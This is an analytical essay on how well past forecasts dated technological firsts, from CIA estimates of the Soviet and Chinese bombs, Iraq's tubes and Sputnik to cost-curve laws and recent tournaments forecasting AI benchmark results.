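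Lack of attention probably made all of this worse. None of the about 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts spent most of their effort on Soviet intentions, and they were right about the central question of whether Moscow was about to attack the West.

### The director's defence

On 17 October 1949, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the agency's estimate of the first Soviet atomic test was off by "a few months" and that he did not think the agency had been surprised. He was counting from mid-1950, about ten months after the test. The committee's chairman, Brian McMahon, then read out the 1949 forecast, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, almost four years after the test. Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

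Hillenkoetter's choice of date does little to excuse the error. His July 1948 memorandum gave mid-1950 as the earliest time at which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible". The test came ten months before that, so his whole range was wrong, whereas a test that only came before his most probable date could have been bad luck. Someone who gave a 2% chance of a Soviet test before 1950 would have a Brier score of 0.96 on that question, close to the worst possible. The memorandum put the most probable date five years away, and the test took place in under fourteen months.

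Representative Chester Holifield gave a better defence: nobody can order intelligence out of Russia the way they order groceries. ORE had very little evidence, and in 1946 its drafters had called their own ten-year projections educated guesswork. But when evidence is poor, a forecast should give a wide range in both directions. ORE allowed for the bomb arriving three years before its most probable date, when it needed to allow for four years.

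### China, 1964: the test site and the missing plutonium

Fifteen years later, American analysts were trying to predict when China would first test a nuclear bomb. They now had photographs from spy planes and satellites, but their forecasts again depended on fissile material, the plutonium or uranium-235 that a bomb needs.

The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (July 1963) considered both routes to a bomb. Analysts had found what they took to be a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, which could not have started before early 1962. They allowed a year to irradiate the fuel and another 9 to 12 months to extract the plutonium and build a device, so the earliest date for a test was early 1964. If the Chinese met normal difficulties, the date would be late 1964 or 1965.

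The uranium route looked much slower. A plant at Lanzhou could enrich uranium, but its main building had at most half the floor area that the analysts thought weapon-grade material would require. Only two of a probable 38 transformers stood beside it. The analysts expected the first weapon-grade uranium in 1966 under the best circumstances, and more probably in 1968 or 1969.

Photographs taken on 6–9 August 1964 showed bunkers and instrument sites under construction around a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, in the far west of China. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), issued on 26 August, reported that analysts were now convinced that this was a nuclear test site and that it could be ready in about two months.

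They still did not expect a test that soon. Baotou was still under construction in September 1963, so they had moved their estimate of the reactor's probable start to early 1964, or late 1963 at the earliest. Adding at least 18 months gave mid-1965. On balance, they concluded that China would not test until after the end of 1964.

China tested on 16 October 1964, 51 days after the estimate. The analysts had been right about when the site would be ready but wrong about the material. American officials had assumed that China would start with plutonium, as earlier nuclear powers had, but the device contained none. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, recounts how debris collected by the Air Force revealed highly enriched uranium, which had come from Lanzhou.

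Four months after the test, analysts still had trouble believing that Lanzhou had fully enriched the uranium. Their best guess, in the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), was that a different process had completed the enrichment. The August forecast had depended on the starting date of the reactor at Baotou, but that reactor had nothing to do with the date of the test.

### Why fissile material outweighed the tower

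The analysts understandably gave more weight to fissile material, since a bomb cannot explode without it, whereas a country can finish a test site and leave it idle. They would have been right to disregard the tower if they had known that China lacked the material, but they knew only that they had not found another source. They had photographed only about half of the places geographically suited to a reactor, and they had seen the building at Lanzhou only from the outside.

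The analysts called it incongruous for China to bring a site so close to readiness without a device to test. They suggested that China's programmes often advanced unevenly and that a place as remote as Lop Nor might need a long lead time. Both explanations were reasonable, but they allowed the analysts to keep their fissile-material estimate unchanged.

The site was evidence about whether China had enough material, but the analysts weighed the two against each other as if they were separate arguments about the date. Suppose they had started with a 10% chance that China had a source of material they hadn't found. Suppose also that a government with enough material would have its site nearly ready 90% of the time, and a government without it only 10% of the time. Seeing the site nearly ready would then raise the chance of a hidden source to 50%. These numbers are invented, but anyone who agreed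 that the site was incongruous should have made some adjustment of this kind.

Others gave the site more weight. On about 11 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that, on balance, their evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless there was a reactor they had not discovered. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, was confident of an early test, and on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that one might come soon.

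The CIA's scientific intelligence office withdrew the August judgement on 15 October, one day before the explosion. In *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Chamberlain (1964) told the agency's deputy director that a test could occur at any time. He argued that the site was complete and flights to the area had resumed. He also argued that the Baotou reactor might have started earlier than the analysts thought, because Baotou had electric power by March 1963. The Baotou argument moved the forecast in the right direction although it concerned the wrong fuel, and a score based only on dates would not reveal that mistake.

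A correct forecast can also mislead, because an agency that always predicts an early date will sometimes be right. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes Air Force intelligence as inclined to exaggerate adversaries' capabilities. Around the start of 1961, when the CIA estimated that China could test in 1963, the Air Force suggested late 1961. In December 1962, the CIA's draft estimate was that the test would more likely come some years after 1963, and the Air Force dissented, correctly, in favour of 1963–64.

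The wording of the estimates also makes them hard to score. In the August estimate, analysts leaned against a test in 1964 but said they could not rule one out. They had said the same in July 1963 about a test "at any time". Richard Ewing, a State Department official, complained that another passage in the 1963 estimate was a "saving" paragraph, which the analysts could later point to and claim to have given warning. A reader might take "cannot be ruled out" to mean 5% or 40%. If the event then happens, the Brier score is 0.90 for a forecast of 5% and 0.36 for one of 40%.

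### Iraq, 2002: tubes for rockets

Like the Soviet calcium evidence, the evidence on Iraq began with a purchase, but it led to the opposite error. In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA took them to be rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. They thought it could build a bomb within a year if it obtained fissile material abroad, and otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009. Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes were central to the case. The agencies also cited purchases of magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which have ordinary industrial uses.

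The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge specialists, disagreed about the tubes. Its analysts thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and a good match for the 81-millimetre artillery rockets that Iraq had been making for years from tubes of the same alloy and size. But the analysts accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the evidence for a revival compelling.

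After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons of mass destruction, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence concluded that the information available at the time had indicated that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached a similar conclusion in 2005. It especially criticised the Army's rocket analysts, who it said should have recognised the tubes but had told their colleagues that they were very unlikely to be for rockets.

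Analysts set aside the Soviet purchase because it conflicted with their ore figure, even though it had only one plausible explanation. The Iraqi purchase had two plausible explanations, and most of the agencies chose the one that fitted what they already believed. Iraq's secrecy about the order was weak evidence of its purpose, because United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any use, and it would have hidden the purchase even if the tubes were for rockets.

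An earlier miss contributed to this false alarm. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger and more advanced than American intelligence had believed. The Silberman–Robb commission thought this experience made analysts reluctant to underestimate Iraq again. In effect, they needed less evidence to raise an alarm. The invasion came before the 2007–2009 forecast could be fully tested, but because searchers found no active programme, this is one of the few cases where an alarm was clearly false rather than just early.

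### Sputnik, 1957: a surprise to the public

When the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, American newspapers and some members of Congress accused the CIA of failing to foresee it. Ryan and Keeley (2017) reviewed the agency's records in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* and argue that the CIA had repeatedly warned President Eisenhower.

The estimates were largely right about the year. In December 1955 the agency judged that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later its scientific office said they might manage it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no effort. The March 1957 estimate was that they could launch one before the end of the year. Only the January 1956 forecast was somewhat early, and it was conditional.

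Predicting when the Soviets would launch a satellite was easier than dating a secret bomb. They had announced in 1955 that they would launch one during the International Geophysical Year, an international scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The rocket would come from a missile programme the CIA was already following. Because being first would bring prestige, the Soviets were also likely to launch soon after they were able to.

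Even so, the agency had forecast only that the Soviets would be able to launch a satellite. An internal CIA review in 1958 described everyone's pride when the estimate came true, then added, "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." A separate post-mortem found that the March 1957 estimate had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Herbert Scoville, who had run the CIA's scientific intelligence, later told trainees that "we guessed right" in this case.

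The evidence about the exact date was much weaker. In April 1957 the CIA saw signs of preparations for a launch, but the same activity could have been for a test of an intercontinental missile, and the Soviets did fly one in August. In early July Allen Dulles, by then the agency's director, told the Defense Department that his analysts had too little evidence to put a probability on a launch date.

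In a report later that month, a Soviet scientist promised a launch in September or October, which proved correct. On 30 September, four days before the launch, another report gave the impression that no launch was imminent, because a Soviet delegate had said the satellite was still being tested. The Soviets talked openly about their plans, but the analysts had no reliable way to tell which statements to believe.

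Eloise Page, who helped to collect the intelligence, remembered it differently. In an interview years later, she said her unit knew Sputnik's launch window, 20 September to 4 October, by May 1957. She said she urged a colonel in the scientific office to tell policymakers, but he refused because he did not believe anything the Soviets said. Ryan and Keeley found no report of the date from before July, so she may have conflated some events. If she was right about the colonel, the CIA had the date and failed to pass it on.

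Ryan and Keeley were writing about the CIA's record in the agency's own journal, which is a reason to rely more on the dated documents than on their verdict. The documents also explain why officials could be calm when nearly everyone else was shocked. The agency had told the president, his advisers and a few senior members of Congress about the prospect of a Soviet satellite. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received five briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957, but the records of those briefings do not mention a satellite.

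A more exact date might not have changed what Eisenhower did. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which promised better scientific instruments, over an Army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. His advisers had warned him that the first country to launch would gain great prestige. He accepted the forecast but did not think coming second would matter much.

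## What larger samples of past forecasts show

The Soviet Union and China both built the bomb sooner than the CIA expected, and Iraq never built one. These three cases are too few to show whether forecasters more often underestimate or overestimate progress. Several researchers have counted the errors in larger samples of forecasts, for nuclear programmes and for technology in general, but the nuclear counts contradict each other.

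### Two opposite counts of nuclear estimates

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount gave the intelligence estimates for each country a single overall rating. Their article *Misestimation* (2014) grew out of a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), which covered American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states that probably tried to develop nuclear weapons. The conference paper found that overestimates of a state's progress were much more common than underestimates or correct estimates. By 2010 the count was nine overestimates out of 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*, a magazine profile of Montgomery.

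Montgomery's main explanation is that existing policy distorts the analysis. In the early 2000s, American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened. Montgomery doubted these warnings because centrifuges from Pakistan did not prove that North Korea had a developed enrichment programme. But in November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a new enrichment plant, which weakened Montgomery's example. The warnings may still have exaggerated the programme's pace, but any judgement that they were overestimates is provisional while the programme remains secret.

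Alex Bollfrass reported nearly the opposite result in Good Authority in 2018. By his count, American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of countries. According to a summary of his study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Bollfrass concentrated on the West German, Chinese, Indian, Argentine and Pakistani programmes, which include none of the three countries that Koch names as overestimated. The unit of counting probably matters too. An agency that wrote twenty accurate reports on a country and one alarmist one could be 95% right if each report counts separately, yet still be judged to have overestimated that country overall.

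A high share of correct estimates also doesn't show that forecasters can predict dates well. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Bollfrass compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina. The agencies usually described current capabilities accurately but were far worse at predicting where a programme was going, mostly because they could not tell what the government wanted. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. This was literally correct, but India tested a device four months after that period ended, which would still have surprised a reader who relied on the prediction.

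### When the false alarms stopped

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) examines the narrower question of how well American intelligence analysts judged whether a given country wanted nuclear weapons or would come to want them, usually within ten years. Miller coded 199 of these judgements from seven intelligence estimates dated 1957 to 1966. A judgement counted as correct if the analysts gave the event more than even odds and it happened, or less than even odds and it did not. Close to 80% were correct, but accuracy changed sharply over the period. The online appendix gives enough detail to reconstruct the counts.

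| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted proliferation, correctly (hits) | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted proliferation, wrongly (false alarms) | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted restraint, wrongly (misses) | 4 | 13 |
| Predicted restraint, correctly | 7 | 92 |
| Share correct | 49% | 87% |

The hit rate barely changed, from 78% to 77%. Nearly all the improvement came from a drop in the false-alarm rate from 72% to 8%. In 1957–58 the analysts predicted proliferation almost as often for countries that held back as for countries that proliferated. Predicting restraint every time would have been right on 25 of the 43 judgements, compared with the analysts' 21.

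They were also far too confident. In 1957–58 they treated proliferation as certain in 14 judgements, six of which were right. The probabilities and outcomes in the appendix give a Brier score of about 0.38 for those two years, much worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything. The score for 1960–66 is about 0.12.

Miller considers several explanations and concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. The estimates had already improved by 1960, before Kennedy took office and new presidents gave proliferation more attention. They improved for American allies such as West Germany and Italy, whereas the Corona spy satellites, which arrived at about the right time, concentrated on countries such as China and India. About a fifth of all judgements were too vague to score, but the share was slightly higher in the 1950s, so the analysts had not improved their record by becoming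 vaguer.

The 199 judgements are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller. West Germany and Japan account for 20 judgements each, and an agency that misread Japan in 1957 was likely to misread it again in 1958. The scores also cover forecasts of intentions over a long period, not of the date of a first test. A 1974 estimate got 89% of its judgements right, about the same as the estimates of the 1960s, so the 1960s results are less likely to have been luck.

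Overconfidence persists among officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they share biases common among the general public, even though they have strong incentives to judge uncertainty well. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

The only firm conclusion from these counts is that American analysts in the late 1950s predicted far too many nuclear powers. It remains unclear whether they tend to expect a bomb too early or too late once a country is trying to build one. Montgomery and Bollfrass give opposite answers, and neither measures the error in years.

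### Why later bomb projects took longer

Another way to get a base rate is to look at how long nuclear weapons projects took instead of at the forecasts. Many people assume that a determined state needs only a few years. Outside the Beltway's *Iran Nukes* quotes a former head of Israeli military intelligence, who wrote that almost any industrialised country could produce a nuclear weapon in four to five years.

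*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans, 2013) lists 17 projects in which a country's top leaders had clearly committed to building a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after an average of about seven years. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and those took about seventeen years on average. Iran's project was still unresolved, and the others had ended without a bomb.

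Even the seventeen-year average is too optimistic for forecasting, because it leaves out the projects that never finished. Fewer than half of the later projects had produced a bomb, so a forecaster using this record alone could not give a median date for a new one. The record also covers very few projects. If three out of ten projects succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

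The slowdown is a problem for forecasts based on input indicators, because projects got slower even as knowledge and equipment became easier to get. A lack of money does not explain why some states failed either, since they had a considerably higher average income per head at the start than the states that succeeded. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars before 1991 and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

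Hymans blames the slowdown on management. Most of the early projects were in states whose institutions kept political leaders from interfering in technical work, while many of the later ones were in states where a strong leader could override the scientists and often did. He thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states accept inspections, played only a minor role, because its safeguards were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began.

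The explanation is plausible, but its detailed evidence comes from four historical case studies, as a review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) notes. China, one of Hymans's cases, tested a bomb nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target, even though Mao interfered constantly in the country's institutions. Hymans credits Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected his experts from politics. That fits the theory, but a forecaster applying it in 1960 would have had to know how Nie ran his laboratories.

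Hymans's figures also help explain how the CIA could forecast dates that were too late and yet commonly be accused of exaggerating. The Soviet and Chinese projects belong to the early, fast group. A forecaster who used the Manhattan Project as a model would have done well with the Soviet Union in 1949 but badly with most projects that began after 1970.

### Experts on "if", numbers on "when"

Nuclear programmes are an unusual sample, because governments hide them and other governments try to stop them. The largest check on ordinary technology forecasts came from the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts verified 310 forecasts in a first round. For the second, finished in 2012, they extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents,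 judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and found the evidence to verify 1,055.

The analysts checked whether each predicted event had happened and whether it had happened near the predicted time. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a theoretical random guess. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate, which means much of the variation in accuracy came from chance or from something they had not recorded.

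Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts from experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, while quantitative forecasts came closest on timing.

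That conclusion is useful but less certain than it sounds, because forecasters choose a method to suit the question. They can extrapolate the speed of computer chips from decades of measurements, but they have no such record for the first household robot, so they ask experts. The quantitative methods may have done better on timing partly because they were used on easier questions.

About half of the assessable forecasts were never judged right or wrong. Failed forecasts are probably overrepresented among these, because it is easier to find a document showing that something happened than one showing that it did not.

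Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it. This is the best evidence that timing errors have no general direction, but it includes only events that have happened, because the wait for other events cannot be measured. It leaves out, for example, a product promised for 1995 that nobody has ever built. Adding such cases would shift the balance towards forecasts that were too early.

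In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how a panel of technologists and futurists rated them. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, and more than half of the innovations had not occurred by 2000. Accuracy varied widely between fields. The list is weak evidence about forecasters in general because it comes from two men who shared an outlook, but nobody chose the 100 items with hindsight.

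Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reported more encouraging results in 2018. They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found their overall accuracy quite high by several measures, though it differed markedly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies meant to have physical effects on the battlefield. These results are mainly evidence of how well forecasters predict whether a capability will arrive, rather than when. A forecast that armies will have a certain kind of drone by 2020 is equally correct whether the drone appears in 1999 or in 2019, so such forecasts can score well even if no one can predict when a threshold will be crossed.

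### Cost curves

The cleanest tests of trend rules use prices. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and backtested six formulas on them. Two did best. One was Wright's law, with $c$ for cost and $x$ for cumulative production:

$$c = a\,x^{-b}.$$

The other was the general form of Moore's law, with $t$ for time:

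$$c = c_0\,e^{-mt}.$$

Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts, but the two were nearly equal, and the reason is simple. In most of the data, production itself grew exponentially. If $x = x_0 e^{gt}$, Wright's law becomes

$$c = a\,x_0^{-b}\,e^{-bgt},$$

which is Moore's law with $m = bg$. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, so that $b$ is about 0.32, and cumulative production grows by 20% a year. Both laws then predict that the cost will fall by about 5.7% a year. They separate only when the growth of production changes, for example because a government starts to subsidise the product.

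Nagy and colleagues measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. The square root of that error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, typically by 2.5% a year, so each extra year added more error than the one before. Farmer and Lafond's later error formula lets a forecaster state a range in advance.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) avoided one weakness of the comparison between experts and formulas by testing both on the same questions. For six energy technologies, they took cost forecasts that experts had made in earlier years, computed what Wright's and Moore's laws would have predicted from the data available at the time, and compared both with the actual costs in 2019. The formulas outperformed the experts overall, but every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy and market changes across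 the whole energy sector were responsible. If so, the six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests.

War on the Rocks' *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* argues that a trend curve drawn through past weapons systems gives a meaningful range for future tanks and similar vehicles, although individual systems scatter around the curve.

### Why a first crossing is harder

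These results don't transfer directly to forecasts of a first nuclear test or a first AI system with a given ability. A cost series begins only when someone has a product to sell, such as the first solar module, so databases of falling costs contain no information about the wait before that point. They also leave out technologies that never worked.

In a forecast of when a threshold will first be crossed, the most uncertain number is usually the level required. That level is easy to state for costs. If the question is when solar power will cost half as much as it does today, the target is in the same units as the data.

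Even for costs, the same error in price can mean very different errors in the date. Suppose the actual price in some year is 20% above the forecast. If the price is falling by 10% a year, it will reach the forecast level less than two years late, but at 2% a year it will take about nine years. Studies of cost curves mostly report the error in price, which is the same in both cases.

Forecasters can also check a price forecast every year and correct it while the error is still small, but a forecast of when a threshold will first be crossed has only one result to check, at the end.

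### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Before anyone ran scored tournaments on AI, the evidence about AI forecasts consisted of published predictions of dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of these in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The predictions contradicted each other considerably. Expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert ones, and then-current predictions looked just like older ones that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

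If people in every decade say "about twenty years", the predicted date gets a year later every year and carries no information about when the crossing will happen. Some observers suspect that forecasters choose twenty years because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that they will have retired by then. The data can't confirm that motive, because people who expect AI within their lifetimes are also more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in 300 years or never, and this would produce a similar cluster.

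The failed predictions are weaker evidence of optimism than they appear. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed by then was too early. Until a threshold is crossed, forecasts can be shown to be too early but not too late. Armstrong and Sotala's stronger finding is the disagreement among the predictions, which are too far apart to all be accurate, whenever the crossing comes.

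### How often a trend jumps

Every trend rule depends on progress continuing without a sudden leap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined how often such leaps happen. By 2020 it had studied 37 technological trends, including ship size, explosive strength and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a hundred years, including the first nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship far larger than any earlier ship.

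About a third of the trends contained at least one such jump, or about half if smaller and less certain jumps are included. The group chose many of the trends because it suspected they contained a jump, so these shares are closer to upper limits than to typical values.

Large jumps were rare in any given year, occurring about once per thousand years of trend data. At that rate, a trend would have about a 1% chance of a large jump over ten years. This figure is very rough, because some of the trends span centuries in which little changed, and a field with thousands of researchers may produce jumps more often. A forecaster who follows twenty trends is also more likely to see a jump in at least one of them.

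A jump in one measure can come with plenty of warning in others. No extrapolation from TNT could have predicted the atomic bomb's explosive power per kilogram. But physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and run the first reactor in 1942, and by then those working on the bomb knew roughly what they were trying to build.

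## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments on AI milestones

The people who made the 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive chose their own definitions of it, and most never expected anyone to check their accuracy. Since 2021, researchers have tested forecasters more strictly. They ask about nearer AI milestones, fix the criteria and deadlines in advance, and compare the recorded answers with what happened.

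Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched an early contest of this kind in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

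One benchmark was MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics competitions. The best system solved 6.9% of them when the forecasting tournament opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far upper tail of their forecast distributions. AI systems improved somewhat faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

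The same forecasters expected the MATH record to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model passed 50% three years earlier, on 30 June 2022, the deadline for the 2022 forecast. The record had been about 7% until then, so the 2022 forecast of 12.7% was too high on 29 June and almost 38 points too low on 30 June. The error at a single deadline can depend heavily on the exact date, but missing by three years on a four-year forecast is a large error wherever the deadline falls.

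Some of the apparent overconfidence may have come from Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a forecast without such limits. The group gave about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

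After this result, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH record reached 69.6%, close to the middle of his range, and that the MMLU record also fell well within his range for that benchmark. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind forecasters again gave a range for MMLU that was far too low. Their median was 72.5%, when by Steinhardt's estimate combining two existing models would already have given 74.2%. These results cover only two questions, so they are weak evidence that people can learn from a surprise, and the Hypermind forecasts show that not everyone does.

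### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a much broader exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge on good predictions as intended.

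By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
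| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The Brier scores on that question are

$$(0.023 - 1)^2 \approx 0.955 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.086 - 1)^2 \approx 0.835,$$

so both groups came close to the worst possible score of 1. The scores make the groups look more alike than they were, because the experts had given the event almost four times the probability. Someone betting on gold would have won about 42 times her stake at the superforecasters' odds and about 11 times at the experts'.

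A good forecaster can give an event a 2.3% chance and see it happen, but four unlikely results are harder to attribute to bad luck. If the four had been independent, the chance of all of them happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. They weren't independent, since the same advances in language models raised several of the scores. With the strongest possible correlation, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So the superforecasters probably underestimated AI, but the evidence is much weaker than four independent surprises would be.

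The forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times as much.

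The AI experts and the climate experts each expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did. As a result, the AI experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, and the climate experts were more wrong. This may help explain why superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

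Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

FRI notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A rule that predicts no change can have a good average score and still miss every crossing, like a forecaster who says "no rain" every day. Good scores for simple rules therefore don't show that a trend line would have predicted Olympiad gold.

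### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started a longer-running project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In November and December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

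This set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of FRI's post pointed out, so the result is only limited evidence that the forecast was about five years too late. GPT-5.2 had solved five problems, while the experts' 14% amounts to about two. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. Five successes in 15 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from roughly 15% to 58%.

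The programming question also counts the best score on any version of the test, so a lucky high score on one set of problems stands even if the model does worse on the next. A forecaster who correctly judged models' underlying ability could therefore still predict too low a score. The experts were wrong about the question as written, but the five-year error overstates how badly they had misjudged AI progress.

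The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts, collected in April and May 2026, of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that an AI model completes four times out of five. The longest horizon for any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

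The panel also said when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert's answer was 2030, the median superforecaster's was 2028 and the public's was 2037. The experts' two answers fit together badly. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is a 2.3-fold increase, which they expected to take eight months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours is a 2.4-fold increase, which they expected to take more than three years. They may have foreseen a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered each question without looking at the other. (The two medians can also come from different people.)

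Panel members have raised their expectations over time. Those who took both the first survey, in the summer of 2025, and this one rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale whose top end represents events comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the two groups. This would fit superforecasters having started too low and learned since, but both groups could also have been reacting to the same news.

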